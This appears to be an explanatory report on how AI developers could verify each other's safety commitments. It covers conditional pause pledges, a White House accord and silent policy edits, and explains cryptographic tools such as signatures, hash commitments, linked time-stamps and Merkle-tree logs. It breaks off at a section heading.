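# How AI developers can verify each other's commitments without a shared trusted record

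## What AI developers promise each other and where the promises are recorded

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, often make commitments, which are promises about their own conduct, such as testing a model before release, letting outsiders audit it, or stopping work under certain conditions. They publish most of these commitments in blog and social media posts, policy pages and joint letters, and no archive that all of them trust keeps the originals. A rival, a government or a member of the public who wants to rely on a commitment has to work out from these scattered texts what the developer promised, then find out whether the developer is doing it.

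This is hardest with a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if other named parties do the same. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published something close to one in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates to 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of the company's development work Claude already does. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause work at the frontier, meaning on the most capable models. They said it lacks that option because no developer can yet check that the others have really stopped. If the means to check existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

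The sentence makes only a weak promise, because "We expect that we would" is a forecast and applies only if the checking systems exist and the other developers slow down. Until both conditions hold, Anthropic cannot break the promise. Favaro and Clark did not say which developers count as near the frontier or how much slower counts as slowing, though they also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The essay also contains a plainer promise, which anyone can check without a rival's help: Anthropic would organise conversations with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies in the coming months and publish the results.

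Favaro and Clark said they made the larger promise conditional because a company could pause alone immediately, but doing so would mostly change who is in the lead. A developer that continued while others paused could take the lead, and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) are far easier to hide than missile silos.

### Two other texts from 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's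 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed as individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request separately, and OpenAI added that it hoped to contribute to the work.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that nobody promised in "Pacing the Frontier" to slow anything down. The statement is good evidence of what a large number of insiders were willing to say in public in July 2026. Apart from OpenAI's stated hope, it provides almost no evidence of what their employers will do, and a reader who later accuses a signer's company of breaking its word over the statement will have misread it.

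The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is nearer to an ordinary promise. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior figures of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who came to the meeting and did not sign, among them Microsoft's chief executive. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the wording at most length. Each company is to have:

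- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, including controls against hacking by the model itself;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

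In the wording IANS quotes, no company made its commitment conditional on what the others do. Baker Botts's *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called the commitments "morally binding."

The accord became easier to check in early December, when officials met the signers and the White House announced dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports three undertakings of different strength. The companies "agreed" to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They "committed" to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The name of an auditor, a written standard and the date of a board meeting would be fairly concrete evidence that the companies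 had taken these steps, but would not show whether the steps do any good. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, asked which agency or document would determine that a company's controls are "robust". Its analysis also raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

### Three questions about any promise

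People who argue about commitments tend to conflate three questions: whether the developer made the promise, whether both sides mean the same thing by it, and whether the developer is keeping it. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and a firm answer to one doesn't help answer the others.

Executives signed the accord at a White House event that the press covered, so there is little doubt about who made the commitment. It is less clear what "robust" means and what the companies will do. Readers disagreed almost immediately about what Anthropic's sentence meant. A commentator in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, took it as a public statement that Anthropic is prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably do the same. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in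 Shanghai, summarised the essay as a call on the major laboratories to slow down or pause, and pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before. Neither summary quite matches the essay, in which Favaro and Clark wrote that the option to slow down or pause would be good to have and that Anthropic expected to use it under certain conditions.

Even people who sign the same text can differ in this way. The Decoder collected comments from signers of "Pacing the Frontier". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

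From here on, this report uses a hypothetical case, which is easier to analyze than the real ones above. Developer A posts on its website, "we will hold training runs above size T until 1 March if B does the same," where T is an amount of computing. Developer B replies in its own post. A third developer, C, watches and has to decide whether to hold its own large runs too.

C first needs to know that A and B really wrote these posts, and then what they agreed to. "Hold" may mean that A will start no new run above T, or that A will also stop the runs already under way. It is also unclear whether two runs of just under T each count as one. "Does the same" leaves open whether B has to act before A is bound. If so, each may wait for the other in good faith while both go on training. Even if C settles these questions, it still doesn't know what is happening in either company's data centres.

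### Five faults of an unsigned record

Both posts are unsigned records, which means several parties can read them but they carry no cryptographic proof of who wrote them. Such a record can fail in five ways.

1. Forgery or repudiation. An intruder takes over B's account and posts an acceptance that B never wrote. Or B did write it, regrets it in February and blames an intruder. C sees the same page in either case.
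2. Silent editing. In January A changes "we will hold" to "we expect to hold" and leaves the date at the top of the page alone.
3. Backdating. B finishes a large run on 9 February, publishes its answer on the 10th and dates it 10 January.
4. Omission. A takes its post down, and a newcomer who looks through A's website in April finds no trace of any promise.
5. Different versions for different readers. A's server sends B a page that says T, and sends C a page that says twice T.

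Records can go missing or be altered without any bad faith. The White House page on the commitments that AI companies made in 2023 contained only the words "Page Not Found" when Longterm Wiki fetched it on 20 March 2026, probably because the administration had changed. "Pacing the Frontier" has a small example of an altered entry. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote, in a remark that thezvi quotes, that he had signed under his real name and that the organisers decided to show his pseudonym instead.

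Accounts of the accord disagree on its length. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page, while The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* describes two pages and gives the accord a slightly different title. Careless reporting is a much likelier explanation than two different documents. But Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump circulated the text as a screenshot on his own platform, Truth Social, and a reader who has only the press accounts cannot settle the question.

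### Hashes and digital signatures

Cryptography has long had tools for some of these faults. The simpler one is the hash, a fixed-length number that a public procedure, called a hash function, computes from text of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives one that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If C recorded the hash of A's post in December, it can compute the hash again in February, and a different result means that A has changed the post.

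This works because nobody can in practice find two texts with the same hash. An attacker would need about 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number, to match the hash of an existing text. A has an easier task as the author of the promise. It could write a strict version and a lax version together, then vary the spacing and wording of both until one of each had the same hash. That would take about 2^128 attempts, which is still far beyond any computer. The lower figure matters here because C has reason to distrust the author.

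Nobody can learn from a hash who wrote the text. For that there is the digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A runs a program once to produce the two keys, which are long numbers that belong together, keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a post *m*, A's computer combines the hash H(*m*) with the secret key *sk*:

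σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

A publishes the result, σ, beside the post. A reader feeds the post, σ and the public key *pk* into a checking program:

Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ) = yes or no

The signature check succeeds only if someone who holds the secret key signed exactly this text. A copy from a stranger's hard disk is therefore as good as one from developer A's own website. This makes a signature much more useful than a familiar web address or a handwritten name in a screenshot.

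Signed posts would make forgery much harder, and they would help expose silent edits if somebody kept the earlier version with its signature. They do little about the other problems. A can sign a post today with last month's date on it. C cannot check the signature on a page it has never seen. A can sign two contradictory versions and show them to different readers, although anyone who later obtains both has proof against A. Signing makes it harder for A to repudiate a post, but A can still claim that someone stole its secret key. C also has to be sure that the public key belongs to A.

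On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that outsiders don't know which systems the findings concern or how serious they are. Signatures are still worth using, but the findings are a reason to prefer newer schemes that should withstand quantum computers, especially when a promise has to stay provable for years. It is also slightly awkward that AI companies are finding the weaknesses, since theirs are the signatures C would be checking.

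### Why there is no common record keeper

Most of these problems would go away if A and B could record their promises with a keeper that they and C all trusted. The keeper would check who is submitting a text, store the exact words, date them by its own clock, keep withdrawn promises along with current ones, and give every reader the same copy. Treaties between states often have such a keeper, called a depositary, which holds the original and issues certified copies. A good keeper might also refuse an entry until A had explained what "hold" means, but it would still not know whether A was keeping its promises.

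The US National Archives holds one partial version of a shared trusted record, a preserved copy of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). In that document, the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Anyone arguing in 2026 that the promises still stand can cite this copy instead of relying on memory.

The US government is not an obvious choice to hold the whole industry's record of promises, though. Nolan describes an administration that restricted and selectively released advanced models over two months with few rules. As a result, two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks. A developer may hesitate to record a frank promise with an authority that can restrict its models this way. The government also had not published the voluntary framework under which federal officials review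 frontier models when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

The prospects for a trusted record are worse across borders. Trump said at the signing of the accord that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and a Chinese developer would have little reason to accept his government's word on what an American company promised. An international body would be the natural alternative, but at a summit in India in February 2026 the US delegation announced what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "the rejection of global governance". The developers could set up their own registry if they could agree on who runs it and if antitrust law allowed it. One OpenAI signer of "Pacing the Frontier" named antitrust law as an obstacle to any coordinated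 slowdown.

For now, private individuals keep some of these records. The list of people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" grew from 1,134 on the first day, as counted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, to 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. On the evening of 28 July, akrolsmir (2026), a private individual, posted *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list at that time, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anyone who uses that copy to check who had signed by then is trusting one volunteer, whom none of the companies chose.

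## Proving who made a promise when nothing is signed

When developer B opens developer A's website and reads A's promise to pause large training runs, B has good reason to think that A published it. Next year B may want to show the promise to C, but by then A may have changed or deleted the page. B's saved copy will convince C only if C already trusts B. This limitation comes from TLS, the protocol that secures https connections.

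### What a secure connection proves

A TLS session opens with an exchange called a handshake. A's server presents a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers trust vouches that a particular public key belongs to A's web address. The server then uses the matching secret key to sign some values that are new to this session, which shows B's browser that it has reached the real site. During the handshake the two computers also agree on a shared secret key, *k*. From then on the server signs nothing. It sends each page *m* with a short checksum, known as a message authentication code or MAC, which it computes from the page and the shared key:

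*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

B's browser repeats the calculation and compares the results. Only A's server and B's browser have *k*, and B knows it did not make *t* itself, so *t* must have come from A's server.

C cannot follow the last step of that argument, because B also holds *k* and could have written a page containing a promise A never made, computed a valid checksum for it and passed both off as A's. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason the checksum cannot show a third party where the data came from. Saving the server's signature from the handshake doesn't help, because that signature covers the opening of the session and not the page. *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) points out that a sender can therefore deny having sent a message, which would let A repudiate a promise that B really saw. It adds that screenshots, the usual substitute, are trivial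 to falsify.

TLSNotary (2025), a software project, partly solves this problem. A third computer, the notary, takes part in B's side of the session, so B never holds the whole key while the page is arriving and cannot forge the checksum. The notary then signs a record of the session. A doesn't have to cooperate or know that this is happening. According to TLSNotary, B can use the software to prove that a website showed specific content on a certain date, and C can ask for signatures from several notaries in case one of them is colluding with B. C then has to trust the notaries instead of B. The method works only if B uses it while the page is still up.

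### The Byzantine generals problem

Without a notary, B and C can still compare notes about what A's site showed them. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when this is enough. They imagined an army camped around a city, whose generals communicate only by messenger and have to settle on one plan although some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. In the case of the three developers, A is the commander, B and C are the lieutenants, and the "order" is the threshold in A's promise. A good procedure has to satisfy two rules:

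1. All honest lieutenants end up with the same order.
2. If the commander is honest, they end up with the order that the commander sent.

A liar may send anything to anyone. The messages are unsigned (Lamport and colleagues call them "oral"), so B can misreport what A told it.

Suppose C hears T from A, while B reports that A's page said 2T. Either B or A may be lying:

| Who lies | What A told B | What A told C | What B tells C |
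|---|---|---|---|
| B | T | T | "A told me 2T" |
| A | 2T | T | "A told me 2T" |

C receives the same two messages in both rows, so it cannot tell them apart. If B is the liar, A is honest and rule 2 obliges C to use T. C therefore has to use T when A is the liar as well. In general, C must always use the threshold A told it directly. The same reasoning applies to B, which A told 2T in the lower row. So when A lies, B and C are both honest but use different thresholds, which breaks rule 1. Further rounds of questions don't help as long as the liar lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer to an earlier paper of theirs for the rigorous version.

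A fourth developer, D, makes the problem solvable. A sends its threshold, T, to B, C and D. Each passes on what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D is the liar, B and C each hold two copies of T and one arbitrary value from D, so both settle on T. If A is the liar and sends three different thresholds, B, C and D pass them on honestly and all hold the same three values. There is no majority, so they all use a default they chose in advance, such as treating A as having promised nothing.

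Coping with *m* liars takes at least 3*m* + 1 parties. Six parties cannot cope with two liars, because if they had a procedure for it, three parties could run the same procedure by playing two roles each. One liar among the three would control only two of the six roles, which the procedure can handle, so three parties could cope with one liar, and the argument above rules that out. Two liars therefore require at least seven parties, and three require at least ten. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 could cope with one liar but not with two.

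Lamport and colleagues show that getting honest parties to agree on roughly the same value is as hard as getting them to agree exactly. The procedure for reaching agreement also takes many messages. With seven parties, two of them liars, the last round alone takes 120.

Signatures remove the limit, so three parties are enough to handle one liar. If A sends C a signed promise of T and B a signed promise of 2T, B and C forward these messages to each other and both see that A signed contradictory promises. They then know that A is the liar and can apply the same default. If B is the liar, it cannot forge A's signature on a promise of 2T, so C sees only T and uses it. The procedure works for any number of parties and liars.

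These results assume that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that the receiver can tell when one is missing. Real developers only partly meet these assumptions. TLS gives B fairly good assurance about the sender. Noticing a missing message requires a deadline and reasonably accurate clocks, so A and B would have to set a time by which each will answer. The basic version also requires that every party can reach every other party directly. Someone also has to decide how many liars to allow for, because the procedure doesn't reveal whether four developers include one liar or two.

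The theorem is also narrower than C's problem. It covers whether honest parties can be certain of acting on the same value, whatever a liar does, but not what A really wrote last year. When A lies in the four-party case, B, C and D may agree on "no promise" even though A made each of them a promise. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty radar sends meaningless readings, the procedure ensures only that every computer uses the same meaningless reading, so an important measurement needs several separate radars. The three-party result therefore rules out only a procedure that is guaranteed to work. C still knows that either A or B is lying, and may have good grounds for suspecting one of them.

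### Archives, press reports and other copies

In practice, C usually looks for sources other than B. Suppose A has deleted its post, and C finds forty social media posts that reproduce it, a news story that quotes it, and a copy in a web archive (a service that saves dated copies of public pages). If all forty posts show the screenshot that B circulated, they add no evidence beyond B's word. The same is true of the news story if the reporter worked from that screenshot. The archive is a second, independent source because it fetched the page directly from A's server.

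Whether two copies are independent depends on what C is worried about. Two archives that fetched the page separately protect C against a dishonest archive, but not against an intruder on A's server, since both would have saved the intruder's text. To rule out an intruder, C needs confirmation from A through another channel, such as a spokesperson's email to a reporter or an executive's remarks in an interview. If A spends a week answering questions about the post, it will be hard for A to deny later that it wrote the post.

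C also needs fewer witnesses than the generals do if it can assume that A showed everybody the same page. An honest majority is then enough, so C needs three separate witnesses if at most one lies, and five if at most two do. But C cannot take that assumption for granted.

Archives are most useful for catching edits. If a copy from 5 December has the old wording and one from 12 January has the new wording, the edit was made between those dates, whatever date A puts on the page. Archives save a page only occasionally, so the gap may be wide, and they can miss a text that was up for a few hours. C also has to trust the archive, because a saved copy contains no proof that it came from A. Ritzdorf and colleagues suggested that archives could store such proofs with the pages, but A's server would have to produce them.

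### Policies that changed without notice

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, follows AI companies' safety policies and publishes the changes and violations it finds on a site called Watchtower (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In early March 2025, it reported on X that Anthropic had deleted commitments it made to the Biden White House in 2023 from its Transparency Hub, a page Anthropic had set up to track how it was keeping them. The deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Promises about AI-generated sexual images remained on the page.

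Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance". He said the company was working on a fix and still followed the White House commitments. His reply is better evidence of what the page used to contain than any saved copy, because it came from the company and accepted the accusers' account of the text. The 23 July 2026 version of Anthropic's hub links to archived copies of its content for each half-year since January 2025. This is an improvement for readers, although the company that made the promises also keeps the copies.

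OpenAI had made a similar policy change a year earlier. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The version published that day dropped those words but kept a broader ban on using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. Hardly anyone had noticed before then, according to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of both versions so readers could compare the wording.

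OpenAI did not dispute the old wording either. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company had rewritten the document to make it clearer and wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply." He would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general. In a fuller reply quoted by Army Technology, the spokesperson mentioned work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses would have allowed such work. That uncertainty explains the deletion much better than a wish for readability does, and it suggests that the change was substantive.

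Outsiders can also be too quick to call a change silent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which get stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, including the test results that would serve as warning signs, before it trained models that needed ASL-3. By the time it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had dropped that promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* first reported the change and then had to add a clarification. Anthropic had not highlighted the change in its version history, but had discussed it in a redline, a PDF marking the differences between two versions, that was linked from the same page. Anthropic also responded that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, which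 is only part of what it had promised.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an earlier version of the policy, which included a promise to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log." The redline arguably keeps that promise as worded, but a reader who relied on the summary would have missed the change.

Developers sometimes revise their promises openly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development when it could not put the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company argued its case for dropping some of the old commitments. The new policy came with a roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* records what happens to them. One entry, on internal attacks against the company's own safeguards, lists when the goal was originally worded (19 February 2026), when it was due, when it was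 completed and when Anthropic took it off the roadmap. OpenAI similarly promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it makes to its own requirements, which it may do if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Should developers simply sign?

A could sign its posts so that B and C wouldn't have to infer who wrote them. This wouldn't require a record keeper whom everyone trusts, only a public key that B and C know to be A's. A could publish the key in company filings, read it out at a press conference and give it to B and C in person. An impostor would then have to falsify all of these.

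A web server can sign what it sends with little delay. Ritzdorf and colleagues built an extension to TLS in which the server signs a summary of the session, including its start time, and a reader can pass the result on. It added less than 1.5 milliseconds to a request for a page of up to 10 kilobytes. However, an automatic signature shows only that the server sent the page, and an intruder who controls the server can get signatures too. For a promise about training runs, A would do better to keep a separate key offline and decide which executives may use it. A should also number its signed statements, as Lamport and colleagues recommend for repeated messages, so that nobody can present last year's promise as the current one.

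Signing would not have prevented any of the edits described above. Neither company denied writing the earlier text, and the arguments were about how much the change mattered and whether readers had been told. But if the old versions had been signed, the critics would not have needed someone reputable to have saved the page.

Legal exposure is one reason for a developer not to sign its commitments, but a signature would probably add little legal risk. It would make it harder to dispute who wrote a text, which companies seldom dispute about their own websites. Companies do consider which of their texts others can enforce. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher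 describes the result as detailed promises that are not legally binding, alongside a legal document that is vague. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond what regulation requires. On either account, the company's legal exposure depends mainly on what each document contains and which law applies to it.

Developers also want to be free to revise their promises, and they have a reasonable argument for it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a promise that nobody can change may make a developer's risk assessments less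 honest. But a developer that signs a promise can still revise it by signing a new version at any time. The signature only stops the developer from pretending that the old version never existed.

The strongest case for leaving messages unsigned is in private talks. Off-the-record messaging, a chat protocol from 2004, was designed to provide deniability. Like TLS, it authenticates each message with a key that both sides share. Once they have finished with a key, their programs publish it, so anyone can then forge messages that would pass as old ones. During the conversation each side knows who is writing, but afterwards neither can use the transcript as cryptographic proof against the other. A and B might want this while they explore terms. A could ask whether B would accept a threshold of half T without giving B a signed offer to show to A's investors or an antitrust authority.

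Deniability offers limited protection, since reporters and courts may well believe a leaked transcript even if it is unsigned. It is also not a good reason for A to leave the final text unsigned. A publishes the promise so that B and C will act on it, which is riskier for them if A can later deny making it. A and B could negotiate in a deniable chat and then sign only what they agree to publish.

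## Fixing the text and date of a promise and exposing later edits

Developer A can put any date on a promise, even a signed one, and can change the wording later if nobody kept the original. Hashes, the short fingerprints of files described earlier, help with both problems, whether or not the text is signed. Developers don't have to trust a single record keeper, but someone does have to keep a few short numbers safe.

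### Hash commitments

Suppose A has chosen the threshold above which it will hold its training runs, but is still negotiating with B and doesn't want to reveal the figure. It does want to be able to show in March that it settled on this figure in December. A can use a hash commitment, a published hash of a text that stays hidden until later:

1. A writes the promise, *m*, and picks a random 256-bit number, *r*.
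2. A joins the two and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one follows directly after the other.
3. In March, A reveals *r* and *m*. C computes H(*r* ‖ *m*) and checks that the result is *c*.

A hash commitment is *hiding* if nobody can work out anything about *m* from *c*, and *binding* if A cannot find a different text that fits the same *c*. The hash function makes it binding, because A cannot in practice find two texts with the same hash.

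The random number *r* keeps A's promise hidden, which matters because promises are easy to guess. B knows roughly what A's text will look like, such as "we will hold training runs above [threshold] until [date]." If B tries 1,000 thresholds, 365 dates and 100 ways of phrasing the sentence, it has 36.5 million candidates. An ordinary computer can hash all of them in about a minute, and if one matches the published hash, B has A's promise. With *r* in front of the text, B would have to try every candidate with each of the 2^256 possible random numbers.

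The random number also needs a fixed length. Otherwise A could hash the sentence "It is false that we will hold our runs" and later claim that the words "It is false that" were the end of the random number. If everybody knows that *r* is exactly 256 bits long, C can reject that claim.

A can still refuse to reveal anything, or say that it has lost *r*. C then knows only that A fixed some text in December. A should therefore announce when it will reveal the promise, so that B and C can hold it against A if it doesn't. Until the promise is revealed, it is also of little use to B, which cannot match a threshold it hasn't seen. Hash commitments are better for proving afterwards what A had decided than for coordinating a pause.

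### Linked time-stamps

If *c* appears only on A's own website, C has only A's word for when it was posted. Haber and Stornetta (*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, 1991) looked for a way to date digital files even when the company that provides the dates is dishonest.

In a simple timestamping service, a client sends in the hash of a document, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never sees the document and doesn't need to store anything. But a client can pay the service to sign a false date.

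Haber and Stornetta prevented this by linking the certificates. The service numbers the requests in order of arrival, and its certificate for request *n* consists of

(*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ)

where *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ identifies the client and *y*ₙ is the hash of the client's document. The last item, *L*ₙ, comes from the previous request:

*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, H(*L*ₙ₋₁))

Since *L*ₙ includes a hash of *L*ₙ₋₁, which includes a hash of the one before, each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client the identity of its sender.

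Suppose B writes its acceptance on 10 February and bribes the service to date it 10 January. The service would have to insert B's hash between two January requests, but the client who made the later request already has a certificate that doesn't include B's hash. The service can't issue certificates for future dates either, because they would have to contain hashes that other clients haven't sent yet. If C is suspicious, it can ask the next client for its certificate, then the client after that, and so on. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only remaining fraud is a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. They also noted that the limits on dates don't depend on the service's signatures.

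If the service regularly prints its latest hash as a newspaper advertisement, even the long fake chain becomes impractical, because a forger would have to replace the printed copies too. Surety, a company that has used these ideas since 1995, does this in the New York Times. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 with the hash circled in red. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta pointed out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) that such notices end up on library microfilm in many places. The newspaper is a record keeper of a sort, but it doesn't have to understand, judge or even see the promises.

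Haber and Stornetta also described a version with no central service, in which a program uses the document's hash to pick several users at random, and each signs the hash with the current date. To get a false date, a cheat would have to keep altering the document until the program picked only accomplices. Random selection makes sense for thousands of users, but in a group as small as the six companies that signed the White House accord, every member could date and sign each hash, and one honest member would be enough to block a false date.

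### What a time-stamp proves about the date

A hash in the newspaper of 14 December shows that the text existed by that day, but not how much older it is. Bayer and colleagues explain that to prove a text is no older than a certain date, its author has to include something nobody could have predicted before then. For example, A could copy the hash from the newspaper of 7 December into its promise. If the newspaper then prints the hash of that promise on 14 December, A must have put the file together in the week between.

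Even then, A may have drafted the wording months earlier and added the newspaper's hash at the last moment. Haber and Stornetta therefore advised generally treating a time-stamp only as evidence that nobody has back-dated a document. This is usually enough for promises, because a developer has more to gain from an earlier date than from a later one. The earliest possible date matters more for statements about the present, such as "we have no run above T under way". If the text includes a recent newspaper hash, A cannot present a statement from last autumn as this week's.

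In the hypothetical case, B finished a large run on 9 February and published its acceptance the next day with a January date. If no newspaper or log from January contains the acceptance's hash, C should treat it as written in February. This rule would also penalize an honest developer that forgot to get a time-stamp, so A, B and C should agree on it beforehand.

Time-stamps can also protect signatures. If A time-stamps its promise together with its signature in December, and a thief steals A's secret key in February, the December signature is still valid. Without the time-stamp, A could claim that the thief had signed the promise.

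A weakness in the hash function would put all earlier time-stamps in doubt. In their 1991 paper, Haber and Stornetta suggested renewing time-stamps with a better function before the old one fails, but they mistakenly recommended time-stamping only the old certificate. Someone who learned to make two documents with the same hash could then attach that certificate to the wrong document. Bayer and colleagues corrected this by having the client time-stamp the document and the certificate together. After the December 2026 warning about weaknesses in some cryptographic systems, a developer whose promise runs for several years ought to plan for such renewals.

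### A Merkle tree of eight promises

Checking one entry in a chain can mean following thousands of links. Bayer and colleagues cut this work by arranging the hashes as a tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used for a directory of public keys. A Merkle tree over eight promises, P1 to P8, looks like this:

```
                  h1-8   (log head)
             /             \
         h1-4               h5-8
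        /    \             /    \
     h1-2    h3-4       h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
    P1  P2  P3  P4     P5  P6  P7  P8
```

Each promise has its own hash in the bottom row, such as h3 = H(0 ‖ P3). Each hash above that row is computed from the two below it, such as h3-4 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4). The 0 and the 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a promise. The hash at the top, called the log head, summarises every entry in the log at that moment, so a change to any promise changes the log head.

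A can prove that P3 is in the log without sending the other seven promises. It sends P3 and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. C already has the log head and works upwards:

- h3 = H(0 ‖ P3)
- h3-4 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
- h1-4 = H(1 ‖ h1-2 ‖ h3-4)
- h1-8 = H(1 ‖ h1-4 ‖ h5-8)

If the last value equals the log head, P3 is the third entry. This is an inclusion proof, and it contains h4, a plain hash of P4. A private promise in the log therefore needs its own random number, for the same reason as before.

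A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose C noted the log head, h1-4, in December, when the log had four entries. In February the log has eight entries and a new head. A sends C a single hash, h5-8, and C computes H(1 ‖ h1-4 ‖ h5-8). If the result equals the new head, the first four promises are all still there, unchanged and in the same order. If A had meanwhile changed "we will hold" to "we expect to hold" in P3, the new head would be computed from a different h1-4, and A could not find a value of h5-8 that made C's result match it.

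One hash is enough here because the four old entries fill exactly half of the new tree. If the log had grown from three entries to seven, C would need four hashes: h3, h4, h1-2 and the combined hash of entries five to seven. C would use h1-2 and h3 to rebuild the old log head, then all four to rebuild the new one.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Developers make far fewer promises than that, so proof size is no reason for them not to keep such a log.

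### Tamper-evident logs in use

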